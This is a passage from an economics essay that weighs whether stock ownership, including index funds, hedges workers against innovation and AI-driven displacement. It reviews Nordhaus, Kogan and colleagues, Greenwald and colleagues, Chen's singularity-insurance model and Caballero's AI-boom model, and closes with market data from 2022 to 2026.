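In present value, the inventor's profits are about $26 and the whole saving is about $1,430, so the inventor's share is about 1.8%. Nordhaus reports 2.2% from the same inputs without showing the calculation, but the gap is small compared with the range of 1.3–3.3% across all the versions in the paper. Lowering the discount rate to 5% makes more difference, reducing the share to 0.6%, because it gives more weight to distant years, when buyers keep almost all of the saving.

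Nordhaus estimated α by comparing productivity growth with profit margins in official American data on non-farm businesses. Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined, and the profit margin is all income from property divided by total costs. In the first of eight versions of the calculation, one extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with a profit margin about 0.39 percentage points higher.

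Suppose productivity growth stayed one point higher for good. Each year's new inventions would add α points to the margin, while erosion removed 20% of whatever extra margin had built up. The two would balance once the extra margin reached α/0.20 points. If that equals 0.39, α is 7.8%. The eight versions give values from 5.9% to 10.4%. (The conversion formula printed in the paper would give more than 100%, so it must be a misprint.)

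The extra margin is exactly αh/(λ − h), where h is the rate of productivity growth. With growth of 1.3% a year, innovators' extra profits come to about 0.5% of costs. Nordhaus calculates that these profits averaged 3.8% of corporate profits from 1948 to 2001 and added 0.19 percentage points a year to the return on capital. Nonfinancial corporations earned 5.9% a year after tax over the last four decades of that period, so rewards for innovation made up very little of their owners' return.

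### How far to trust the estimate

The 20% erosion rate is an assumption, based on how quickly companies stop paying to renew their patents. In the first version of the estimate, α would be 3.9% if profits eroded at 10% a year and 15.7% if they eroded at 40%. Innovators' total profits would hardly change, at 0.60% of output with the lower rate and 0.53% with the higher. This is because the data show only how much profit has accumulated, and a large share that erodes quickly leaves about as much as a small share that lasts. The total is therefore more reliable than the 7% estimate of α.

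A more serious problem is that the method misses steady profits, because it attributes to innovation only the part of the margin that rises and falls with productivity growth. If a company invents something and charges a monopoly price for thirty years, its profits raise the margin whether productivity grows quickly or slowly, and the calculation counts most of them as ordinary return on capital. This would make the 2.2% estimate too low.

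The business cycle could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. In a recovery, idle factories restart, and both productivity and profits rise without any new invention. Nordhaus blames the cycle for the failure of a more ambitious version, which tried to estimate year-to-year changes in profits and produced negative rates of erosion. However, the versions based on ten-year averages, which smooth out most of the cycle, gave higher values of α than the annual ones. The cycle is therefore probably not the source of the result, although the ten-year periods overlap and so provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

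The 2.2% also covers every source of productivity growth, including knowledge that nobody owns, such as better weather forecasts. A company with a good patent usually keeps much more than 2.2% of its invention's value. International trade makes the figure even less precise, because American companies profit from their inventions abroad while foreign inventions raise American productivity, and Nordhaus could not tell which effect was larger.

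An estimate for the whole economy is useful for judging index funds because it includes both the profits of successful innovators and the losses of unsuccessful ones. But it also includes private companies, whose profits an index fund does not receive.

### Differences between industries

Drug companies hold strong patents on well-defined products and may capture a large fraction of the benefit, as NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains. In farming, by contrast, neither farmers nor equipment makers have earned unusually high profits, even though productivity has grown very quickly.

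Besides patents, companies can protect their returns by being first and by learning to produce more cheaply with experience. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), who surveyed the conditions for capturing returns in more than a hundred manufacturing industries, point to earlier research that documented the value of both in aircraft and semiconductors. Years of production experience are harder for a rival to acquire than the information in a patent.

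Nordhaus thought companies would struggle to capture the gains from computing and the internet, because information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy. For example, an encyclopedia once took many scholars to imitate, but by 2004 one was available online at no charge. To apply this to the boom of the late 1990s, he assumed that the "new economy" made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and that its productivity growth jumped to 15% a year. If its companies could keep most of the benefit (the paper gives both 90% and half), their shares would be worth an extra $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep 7%, the extra value would be $410 billion.

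In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus blamed the bubble on this mistake. An alchemist who learned to make gold cheaply would be rich only until everyone else learned too and the price of gold fell.

The argument was right about most dot-com companies and about encyclopedias, but wrong about some of the largest companies that followed. Software and search engines had other barriers to competition, such as the advantage of a product that everyone else already uses. The five companies at the top of Bessembinder's list, all in technology, account for about $19 trillion of shareholder wealth. That does not by itself refute the 2.2% estimate, since the benefit to their users may have been many times larger.

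### A small part of a very large gain

Innovators can make a lot of money by keeping only about 2% of a very large benefit. In a hypothetical economy with output of $30 trillion a year, a new technology raises output by 20%, or $6 trillion a year. If that benefit grows 3% a year and is discounted at 10%, it is worth about $86 trillion today, more than the $60 trillion value of all the economy's listed shares. Innovators who keep 2.2% of it gain $1.9 trillion, enough to create one of the largest companies in the world.

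For someone who owns the whole market, the same $1.9 trillion would be a one-time gain of about 3%, even if listed companies received all of it. If the technology doubled output, the gain would be about 16%. For a 20% increase in output to raise the market's value by 50%, innovators would have to keep about 35% of the benefit.

Nordhaus also calculated that if productivity growth rose permanently from 1% to 2% a year, the present value of innovators' profits would rise from 4.8% to 10.8% of a year's corporate output. Shareholders would receive a one-time gain worth about three weeks of corporate output, while the economy would be roughly a third larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been.

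These figures leave out the normal return on capital, which makes up most of what shareholders earn. If a company spends $1 billion on research and earns it back plus a normal return, its shareholders have done well, even though the company has made no Schumpeterian profit. A technology that needs many new factories or data centres will also produce more normal profit in total, but because of dilution, existing shareholders receive that profit only if they help to pay for them. Nordhaus's estimate therefore implies that inventions add little to what shareholders would have earned anyway, not that shares are a bad investment in an inventive economy.

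### What patents were worth to their owners

Share prices are another way to measure what innovators keep. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues valued 1.8 million American patents granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. The patent office grants patents on Tuesdays, so they measured each company's return from Tuesday to Thursday, minus the market's return.

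Most of the remaining return is unrelated to the patent. When the patent office granted Amazon a patent on product recommendations in November 2001, Amazon's shares rose 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its value. The method attributes only part of that rise to the patent. Kogan and colleagues compared how much shares move in weeks with and without a grant, and estimated that patents cause only about 1.5% of the variance in these three-day returns. They attributed 0.32% of the owner's market value to the average patent, and more than 1.07% to only one patent in a hundred. They then multiplied every value by 2.27 because investors had already given the average application a 56% chance of success, so the grant moved the price by only the remaining 44% of the patent's value.

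Kogan and colleagues estimate that the median patent was worth $3.2 million and the mean $10.4 million, both in 1982 dollars, but they admit that these values look rather high. In a survey of European inventors, about 68% of patents were worth less than €1 million. The method also assumes that every patent has a positive value, even if the share price fell. A different assumption about the average lowers the median to $1.8 million. Multiplying the mean by the number of patents gives about $19 trillion in 1982 dollars, or roughly $60 trillion today. That is much more than the net wealth that all listed American companies together created up to 2016, which Bessembinder originally reported as about $35 trillion, or $42.6 trillion in 2025 dollars.

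The patent values also suggest a far larger reward for innovation than Nordhaus found. For the average company in industries that patent, a year's new patents were worth 3.1% of the accounting value of its assets, whereas Nordhaus found extra profits of 0.19% of capital a year. Patent values include all future profits and Nordhaus's figure covers only one year's, but the two measures should be broadly similar when innovation is steady.

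Part of the gap comes from what each measure includes. A patent's value is what the company expects to earn from it after the research is finished, so some of that money only repays the cost of the research. Nordhaus counts only what is left after a normal return on that cost. A patent can also be valuable because it takes sales from competitors, and in data for the whole economy the owner's gain and the competitors' losses largely cancel out.

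Kogan and colleagues measured those losses. A company's profits were 4.6% higher after five years when its own innovation was one standard deviation higher, and 3.8% lower when its competitors' innovation was. An index investor owns both the innovator and its listed competitors, so only the net effect matters. Kogan and colleagues found that, net of the losses, innovation could account for growth of up to 0.8% a year in listed companies' total profits.

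Innovation could also account for up to 0.7% annual growth in the companies' capital. If capital grew nearly as fast as profits, most of the extra profit may have been an ordinary return on extra investment, which is close to Nordhaus's result. These are correlations among surviving companies, and fast-growing companies may simply apply for more patents.

The industry results also suggest that inventiveness alone is a poor reason to buy shares in the most inventive companies. Drugs, cars and chemicals were the most innovative industries by this measure. Tobacco was among the least innovative, yet it had the highest return of the fifteen American industries with records from 1900.

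### Income that moved from workers to shareholders

Shareholders can also gain when companies keep more of what the economy already produces. Greenwald and colleagues tried to measure how much of the rise in share values came from this. In their model, a small group of shareholders sets share prices, while workers live mainly on their wages. Output growth, the profit share, interest rates and the price of risk (the extra return shareholders demand for bearing risk) change over time. They fitted the model to American data from 1952 to 2017 and calculated how share values would have moved if each of the four had changed alone.

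The table shows the paper's results for 1989–2017 beside those of an earlier, 2019 version that covered only nonfinancial companies. The last column shows how much each cause alone would have multiplied the real value of shares per person over the 29 years, with the published percentages treated as parts of the 7.2% yearly growth rate.

| Cause | 2019 version | Published version | Value multiplied by |
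|---|---|---|---|
| Income moving to shareholders | 54% | 40% | 2.2 |
| Economic growth | 24% | 25% | 1.7 |
| Lower price of risk | 11% | 21% | 1.5 |
| Lower interest rates | 11% | 14% | 1.3 |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 7.5 |

The share attributed to redistribution fell by about a quarter between the versions, but redistribution remained the largest cause. Its effect on stock prices is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on how long investors expect the redistribution to last. Suppose a company earns $10 a year with no growth, and investors discount its profits at 7%. If its annual profit rises to $14 permanently, its stock price should rise 40%. If the profit will return to $10 after five years, the price should rise only about 11%. Nobody can observe what investors expected, so the model's estimate of their expectations is based on how the profit share behaved in the past.

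Redistribution was not a regular feature of the earlier decades. Greenwald and colleagues find that share values grew only a third as much from 1952 to 1988. Economic growth alone would have raised them more, but the other causes together reduced the increase. Jet aircraft, television and the first commercial computers spread in those years. Workers and shareholders both became richer, so workers had little need for shares as protection against lost pay.

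### Disputes over the labour share and market power

US official statistics put labour's share of income in business outside farming at about 63% in 2000 and 57% in 2016. Some of that fall may come from how it is measured. Statisticians have to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is pay rather than profit, and Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that the method of guessing accounted for about a third of the decline. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that the long decline disappears if the accounts treat software and research as running costs, as they once did, rather than as investment.

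Greenwald and colleagues avoid the first problem by studying corporations, which have no self-employed owners in the usual sense. The second problem matters less for share prices than for the labour share, because money that a company must keep spending on research is not available for dividends, however accountants classify it.

Other economists accept the fall but disagree about its cause. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American company's markup, the gap between its price and the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21% of that cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. If so, companies gained a great deal of market power. But their estimate left marketing and management out of the cost of production. James Traina showed that including them removes most of the rise, because companies were spending more on those activities and less on making goods.

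David Autor and four colleagues found that the labour share fell mainly because sales moved to very large, productive companies, which spend less of their revenue on wages. The typical company's labour share changed much less. The large companies might have grown by being better than their rivals or by keeping rivals out, and their size alone does not show which.

When a company spends $5 less on wages, existing shareholders gain if the $5 becomes pure profit, because their shares become more valuable. They are no better off if the $5 goes to an ordinary return on new equipment, which fairly compensates whoever paid for it. Simcha Barkai calculated that wages and the cost of capital both fell as shares of output from 1984 to 2014, so the share going to pure profit rose. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman object that this result depends on falling interest rates having made capital cheaper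 for companies, and that the same method implies implausible profits in earlier decades.

Some of the profits also came from sources other than workers. Michael Smolyansky, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2023 that lower interest payments and lower corporate taxes accounted for more than 40% of the real growth in corporate profits between 1989 and 2019. Greenwald and colleagues say the redistribution came "primarily" from labour, which allows for other sources, but their own 40% figure is best read as an upper limit on how much of the rise in share values came at workers' expense.

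### How both findings can hold

Profits are a small part of output, so a modest shift of income from wages to profits raises profits by a large percentage. Suppose companies produce $100 of output, of which $65 goes to wages, $10 to profit, and the rest to taxes, interest and replacing worn-out equipment. If an invention raises output by $20 and innovators keep 2% of that, or $0.40, profit rises by 4%. If instead $4 moves from wages to profit while output stays the same, workers lose about 6% of their pay and profit rises by 40%.

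The second change would hardly appear in Nordhaus's estimate. His method detects profits that rise when productivity grows faster, but Greenwald and colleagues describe a shift that happened as growth slowed. Most of the fall in the labour share also came after Nordhaus's data end in 2001. Innovators may therefore have kept very little of what they added to output, even as companies in general took a larger share of the total.

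Technology could still have caused some of the shift. A machine that replaces workers might reduce the labour share even if competition leaves its inventor with almost nothing. Whether shareholders gain then depends on whether the companies that use the machine keep the saved wages or competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices.

The years after 1989 are the strongest historical evidence that shares can be a hedge for workers. In the other cases, shareholders either gained while pay was also rising or lost money on a technology that went on to succeed. After 1989, much of shareholders' gain was income that workers would otherwise have received. If every household had owned shares in proportion to its pay, each would have gained through its shares roughly what it lost in wages to listed companies' profits.

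Most households owned far too little stock to offset a fall in labor's share of national income. *Capital Share Risk in U.S. Asset Pricing*, by Martin Lettau, Sydney Ludvigson and Sai Ma, compares capital's share of national income with the income of households ranked by how much stock they own. When capital's share rose, the top 5–10%, who hardly needed the hedge, received a larger part of all income and the bottom 90% received a smaller part.

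American workers' average pay still grew during this period, though more slowly than output, and the labour share fell by only a few percentage points over many years. The period therefore cannot show how shares would perform if millions of people lost most of their earnings at once. Governments might then tax profits more heavily, or customers might have too little money to keep companies' sales up.

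The gain also went to earlier shareholders, because share prices already reflected the higher profit share by 2017. The figures in the table imply that share values would fall by about 55% if the shift reversed completely and nothing else changed. Workers' pay would rise faster than output during the reversal, so workers who own shares would at least take the loss when they could better afford it.

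## What economic models say about shares as insurance against displacement

If investors bought shares as insurance against displacement, they would raise the price of those shares and lower their return in years when displacement didn't happen. Past returns can't show how large this reduction is, because nobody recorded how likely investors thought displacement was. Economists have therefore built models of what people would pay for the protection. The models differ on which shares provide it, and even on who needs it.

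### Firms that do not exist yet

*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) models an economy of overlapping generations. Young people arrive with new ideas and up-to-date skills, while older people own the existing firms and have skills suited to existing methods. Competition from a burst of innovation lowers the profits of existing firms and, at the same time, reduces what older workers can earn for the rest of their careers.

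Older people would like to own part of the new firms as protection against displacement, but many future founders are still children or not yet born, and cannot sell shares in companies they have not thought of. Economists call this an incomplete market, in which people cannot insure against a risk because nobody can buy the asset that would offset it. A whole-market fund doesn't solve the problem because it holds only firms that exist today.

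Growth shares offer partial protection. These are shares in companies whose market value is high compared with the assets in their accounts, usually because investors expect them to win new business. Value shares are shares in companies whose market value is low by the same measure. When a new technology arrives, a growth firm has little old business to lose and a better chance than a value firm of getting some of the new business.

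Suppose value firms earn $90 in profits and growth firms earn $10. An innovation then raises total profits from $100 to $120, but newly founded firms earn $40 of that. Value firms' profits fall to $65 and growth firms' profits rise to $15. For someone who owns all the existing firms, profits have fallen 20%, although the economy's profits rose 20%. Growth firms' profits rose 50%, but the extra $5 replaces only a fifth of the $25 that value firms lost. Growth shares can protect a few investors who own a lot of them, but not everyone at once, and their price rises if everyone tries to buy them.

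Growth shares should therefore earn less than value shares on average, and historically they have. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) puts the gap between the most growth-like and most value-like tenths of American companies at about 6.5 percentage points a year. That is about as large as the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, which was 6.3 points in the same data.

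This suggests another explanation for why cheap industries beat expensive ones over the twentieth century. Buyers of expensive shares may have knowingly paid for insurance rather than made a mistake. Returns alone can't separate the two explanations, so Gârleanu and colleagues also looked at household spending. If innovation displaces older people, generations that enter the economy after a burst of innovation should live better than those already established. They estimated the size of the displacement from differences in consumption between generations, and the results supported their model.

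### Shareholders who fall behind

The 2012 model leaves out inequality between people of the same generation, which accounts for most inequality. In *Left Behind*, the winners are a lucky few of every age. An inventor has an idea for a project but needs a company to carry it out, and the two bargain over how to split the project's value after the cost of investment. "Inventor" means anyone who shares in that value apart from the owners of listed securities, including founders, early employees, venture capitalists and executives.

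Kogan and colleagues estimate that inventors keep 77% of the value of new projects and public investors get the other 23%. This is compatible with Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the benefits of new technology, because the 77% is a share of what remains after customers have gained from lower prices.

Households cannot sell claims on their future ideas, so each keeps a small chance of a large gain. The companies they own pay inventors every year, and each household has about a 0.13% chance a year of becoming one. Suppose these payments reduce each household's share of total wealth by 1% a year. To keep the average share unchanged, a household that innovates must gain about 7.7 times its existing wealth.

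Over forty years, about 95% of households never innovate, and their share of total wealth falls by a third. If total wealth grows 2% a year, these shareholders end up 48% richer, while total wealth rises 121%. This example leaves out births and deaths, which the model includes. In the full model, shareholders still want insurance, mainly because Kogan and colleagues assume that people care a great deal about how much they consume compared with everyone else. Someone who cared only about their own consumption would have much less reason to buy it.

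The model also includes two kinds of progress. Some improvements, such as a better way of organising work, make existing equipment more productive and raise the value of nearly all companies. Others are built into new equipment and help only the firms that buy it. The second kind lowers the total value of the stock market at first, because existing equipment loses more value than new opportunities add. Companies also cut dividends to pay for the new investment.

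In this model, wages rise at once when existing equipment becomes more productive, and gradually when progress comes built into new equipment. In the second case, higher wages are one reason that profits at old firms fall. Shareholders are therefore the ones who need insurance, and a worker who owned no shares would do fairly well. The model is a poor guide to a technology that replaces labour, but it explains how owners of the whole market could lose from a technology that raises output.

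To test the model, Kogan and colleagues used the patent values described in the previous section to measure how much new ideas were worth relative to the stock market. Consistent with the model, when this measure rose, investment and inequality also rose, growth shares did better than value shares, and the overall market did worse. But the measure leaves out private companies and unpatented inventions, where inventors may keep the most of the value they create.

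The 77% estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error is 39 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to more than 100%. The model fits the history of share returns worse if inventors keep nothing, but the data barely narrow down how much they keep.

### The price of insurance against an AI singularity

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applies the same idea to a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In the model, a typical household sets the prices of listed shares, while AI owners hold restricted equity, which the household can't buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", in which output rises but the household receives a smaller fraction of it.

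In the baseline, output rises by 50% and the household's share halves, so its consumption falls by 25%. The whole market's dividends grow 1.5-fold, and AI companies' part of them rises from 15% to 32%. AI companies' dividends therefore grow 3.2-fold (0.32 ÷ 0.15 × 1.5), while other companies' dividends grow 1.2-fold.

The household values a share by what it will be worth next year, giving more weight to money that arrives when the household is poor:

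price today = average of [β × (c′/c)^(−γ) × (next year's price + dividend)]

Here c is this year's consumption, c′ is next year's, β is 0.96 because people prefer money sooner, and γ is 4, which represents a moderate dislike of risk. When consumption is 25% lower, an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4) ≈ 3.16 times as much to the household. A 1% chance of the event therefore affects prices about as much as a 3% chance would if a dollar were worth the same to the household either way.

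For companies outside AI, the equation gives a simple formula. With normal growth g of 2% a year and a 1% yearly chance of the event:

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2] ≈ 0.930

price-dividend ratio = A / (1 − A) ≈ 13.3

The same formula would give a ratio of about 76 for AI companies, but it assumes that their dividends could grow 3.2-fold in every future singularity. Once they pay 32% of all dividends, a second singularity would raise their dividends only about 2.1-fold. Allowing for this reduces the ratio to 26.5, still twice the ratio for other companies. If a singularity were impossible, both ratios would be about 9.5.

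These ratios determine the cost of the insurance. In a year without a singularity, dividends and prices both grow 2%, so the return is 1.02 × (1 + 1/ratio) − 1. The table also shows the return in a year with a singularity and the average over both kinds of year, calculated from the same equations.

| | AI companies | Other companies | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-dividend ratio | 26.5 | 13.3 | 15.3 |
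| Return without the event | 5.8% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| Return in the year of the event | 152% | 32% | 63% |
| Average return | 7.3% | 9.9% | 9.2% |

In each year without a singularity, AI shares return almost four percentage points less than other shares. There is an 82% chance of twenty such years in a row, in which case $100 grows to about $310 in AI shares and $630 in other shares. Including the years when the insurance pays out, it costs an average of about 2.6 points a year.

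An index fund is also a hedge in this model, and a cheaper one than AI shares, so an ordinary saver would get some protection without choosing them. The fund returns about one percentage point less than non-AI shares in ordinary years and gains 63% in the year when the household's consumption falls by a quarter.

The price of the insurance depends heavily on how likely people think the event is. At a 0.1% yearly chance, the ratios are 10.4 for AI companies and 9.8 for others, so the insurance costs almost nothing. At 0.5%, they are 15.5 and 11.1. The possibility of human extinction lowers the price, because no insurance can pay out after that. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI companies' ratio falls from 26.5 to 20.5 if one in five singularities would cause extinction.

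### Limits of the calculation

The household in Chen's model loses 25% of its consumption whatever it owns, because the loss is an assumption and isn't calculated from wages and investments. Suppose half of the household's consumption came from dividends on the whole market. Those dividends would grow by 50%, enough to pay for 75% of its old consumption. Its consumption could then fall by 25% only if it lost all its other income. The model gives the price that a household facing a fixed loss would put on a little extra protection, so it can't be used to calculate how many shares would keep a worker safe.

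Wages don't appear separately in the model either. Listed companies' dividends add up to everything the economy consumes, and the household and the AI owners divide the total. No new companies list, so existing shareholders aren't diluted. These assumptions largely guarantee that the whole market gains from AI, whereas Gârleanu and colleagues show how existing firms could lose.

The model also can't price the market for people who expect AI to replace most work soon. If the yearly chance of a singularity is above about 2.8%, the equation gives no finite price even with the baseline losses, partly because singularities can recur, each cutting the household's consumption by another quarter. In Chen's example of a larger event, in which output grows tenfold and the household's consumption halves, there is no finite price at a yearly chance of only 0.5%. Real buyers can't pay an infinite price,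 so the formula doesn't describe them in these cases.

Even in the baseline, the pricing equation implies a safe interest rate of about 10.4% a year after inflation, more than the 9.2% average return on the market. Investors in the model accept the lower return on shares because shares pay off when investors are poor. In reality, American shares have earned far more than safe assets for more than a century. Chen leaves out ordinary recessions, when shares do badly, and that risk has probably affected share prices much more than their value as insurance against AI.

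Buyers will pay extra for shares as insurance only if they think AI is likely enough to hurt them. In an extension, Chen allows for a good singularity, in which the household's share of output rises from 70% to 100% and its consumption more than doubles. An extra dollar is then worth only about 5% of what it was before. If the good outcome has a 70% chance, as in Chen's example, and γ is still 4, the average value of an extra dollar after the event is 0.3 × 3.16 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 1, about the same as before. Investors would still pay for the higher dividends they expected, but nothing extra for protection.

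That extension models whether the household would stop AI development if it could. In a numerical example with a stronger dislike of risk, the household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to do so, even though the good outcome is more than twice as likely as the bad one. If it could buy the restricted equity, it would let development continue.

In the preface to this AI-written paper, Chen warns that the general proposition about blocking AI is incorrect as written. It holds only without extinction risk. The treatment of extinction is strange, because the formula gives extinction a value of zero and every level of consumption a negative value, so the household would rather die out than live at any standard of living. This mistake doesn't affect the price-dividend ratios above, which follow from the equations.

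### A boom that raises wages

AI could do people's work without lowering their pay. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes an economy in which wages never fall below their starting level and investors bear the losses from a fall in share prices. In the model, workers own no assets and spend what they earn, while a separate group of capitalists owns all the companies.

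Data centres in this model do tasks that people used to do, so they add to the supply of labour. But all labour, human or artificial, works with ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The wage depends on how much ordinary capital there is for each unit of labour:

wage = constant × (ordinary capital / effective labour)^α

Effective labour includes people and AI, and α is the share of output that ordinary capital earns. As companies add AI labour, ordinary capital becomes scarcer relative to labour and more profitable, so companies invest in both. Eventually AI runs into a limit, such as the supply of electricity, and all further investment goes into ordinary capital. In the illustration below, α is one third, and everything except the workers' share starts at 100.

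| | Effective labour | Ordinary capital | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI spreads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| AI reaches its limit | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| More ordinary investment | 200 | 300 | 229 | 114 | 33% |

Workers' share of output halves, but their pay does not fall and later rises 14%. A falling labour share alone therefore does not show that workers need a hedge.

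The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. The high level can sustain itself because AI moves income to capitalists, who save more as they get richer and accept lower returns. But sensible investors starting from the low level would never pay share prices high enough to finance the move to the high one. The economy makes that move only if investors overestimate returns for a while, which raises share prices and investment. Pástor and Veronesi also explain a boom and crash through learning about a new technology, but in their model the boom doesn't leave a large stock of capital.

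Investors become less optimistic as the evidence disappoints them. If companies have already built enough capital by then, share prices fall back but the capital remains, and wages end up higher. If optimism fades too soon, prices crash, companies let the extra capital wear out, and wages return to where they started. During the boom, investors earn less than they expected and cut their spending to pay for the construction, but those who hold their shares through a successful boom own part of a much larger economy at the end.

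This model implies that shares would not hedge the wages of a worker with a pension. If the boom succeeds, shares lose value relative to the capital behind them while wages hold steady or rise. If it fails, wages and share prices fall back together. Workers own nothing in the model, so it leaves out the loss to their pensions.

Caballero proves that building more AI doesn't lower wages if the AI's productivity stays the same. If each data centre could suddenly do twice as much work, companies would use more AI labour for each unit of ordinary capital. With α at one third, the formula implies that wages would then fall by about 21% while AI was still spreading. AI systems have been improving quickly, which makes the result much less reassuring for workers.

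### Telling the models apart

The biggest disagreement for index fund owners is whether listed companies as a whole gain. In Chen's model, their dividends keep up with output, but in the models of Gârleanu and Kogan, new firms and inventors take enough of the gains that existing shareholders lose. The answer depends on how much of AI's profit goes to companies that were already listed. If new companies received a third of all dividends after Chen's singularity, existing shares would pay exactly what they paid before. Company accounts and records of new listings could show whether profit is shifting to new companies, though private companies publish less.

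Whether workers need the hedge depends on how wages change as AI gets cheaper and better. Economists could compare pay with the amount of ordinary equipment per worker in industries that adopt AI early. If pay falls even where companies also invest heavily in ordinary equipment, Caballero's wage result will look weak. If pay doesn't fall there, Chen's 25% loss will look too pessimistic, at least for the early stages of AI.

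Past returns on AI shares are weak evidence on whether investors value them as insurance. Chen notes that the Nasdaq has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, although owners of insurance should earn less in years when it doesn't pay out. But the price of insurance also rises when people start to think they need it. In Chen's table, an increase in the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.1% to 0.8% would raise the price of AI shares about 60% more than the price of other shares. Faster growth in technology companies' profits could also explain the Nasdaq's larger rise, without any demand for insurance.

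Interest rates are ambiguous too. Caballero cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi which found that yields on long-term American government bonds fall around major AI model releases. Caballero takes this as a sign that AI will lead to more saving and lower interest rates in the long run. Chen's equation also implies a lower rate, because people who fear displacement want to save more. Short-term rates might be more informative, since they rise during the boom in Caballero's model but fall in Chen's when people fear displacement more.

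The most direct test would compare how share prices and expected pay respond to the same news. Chen's explanation requires AI shares to rise on news that leads workers to expect lower pay. If the shares rise mainly on news that also raises expected pay, insurance is unlikely to explain their high price.

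## What AI has done for shareholders so far

Investors have had four years to react to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request. The S&P 500 stood at 4,080 when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 4 December 2026 it closed at 7,297, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The index gained 79%, or 15.6% a year, before dividends. With dividends included and inflation subtracted, the return was roughly 13% a year, about twice the average for American shares from 1900 to 2025.

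This result depends on both dates. ChatGPT appeared seven weeks after a market low. Faridi reports in *S&P 500 Doubles In AI Powered US Stock Market Run* (2026) that the index had gained about 118% from that low by mid-October 2026. From its January 2022 peak, the index had gained only 52% by 4 December, or 8.9% a year.

The gains also shrank quickly in autumn 2026. On 6 October the index set a record, and its companies were worth about $70 trillion. Over the next six weeks it lost roughly $8 trillion, then regained about $3 trillion in a single day, according to *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In late November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, Reuters reported in *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

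### How much came from AI companies

Forty-two AI-related companies accounted for two thirds of the S&P 500's rise since 2024, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Wall Street* (2026). *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) uses a nearly identical list: 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four equipment makers. These companies made up 48.7% of the index's value in October 2026. Among past booms, Bianco found a higher peak share only for nineteenth-century railways.

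Ignoring new shares and changes in membership, these figures imply that the AI companies' combined value has a little more than doubled since the end of 2023, while the rest of the index has risen by about a third. A rise of a third in under three years is about 11% a year, so index investors would have done well even without the AI companies. The list of AI companies was chosen with hindsight, which makes their gain look larger, and several of them, such as Amazon, still earn much of their money from older businesses.

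The typical company did worse than the index. On 21 October the median S&P 500 share was about 15% below its own peak while the index was setting records (EconoTimes, *The S&P 500's Median Stock Stays 15% Below Its Peak*). On 4 December the index fell 1.5% even though more of its shares rose than fell (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

The best-performing shares have also changed during the boom. By August 2026 the share prices of the seven largest technology companies had barely changed that year, and other suppliers of the AI industry had produced most of the gains, according to Richmond (2026), in *JPMorgan Strategist*. Index investors owned the new leaders without predicting the change. But they put nearly half of any new money into AI companies. If those companies fell 82%, as technology shares did after March 2000, and the rest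 of the index held its value, the index would lose about 40%.

### Following the money

Chipmakers have already earned very large profits. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its share price still depends on how long these profits last. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the shares fell 23% in the week Nvidia reported them, partly because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. He returned the following Monday and the shares jumped 33%.

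Most of Nvidia's revenue is investment spending by other companies. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five companies building most of the AI infrastructure.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
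| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The totals include spending abroad and on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the 2026 forecast is well above the peak of telecoms investment in the late 1990s, which was about 1.5% of GDP.

Accounting rules make the early years of such a boom look more profitable than they are. Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computing power, buys $100 of Nvidia chips that will last five years. At its current margin, Nvidia records about $56 of profit straight away. The cloud company spreads the cost over five years, so it records only $20 in the first. An index fund owns both companies, and their combined profit rises by about $36 that year before any customer has paid to use the chips. If no customer ever pays, the two companies together lose about $44 over the five years.

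Model developers, which rent much of this computing power, have fast-growing revenue but uncertain profits. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) describes a securities filing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

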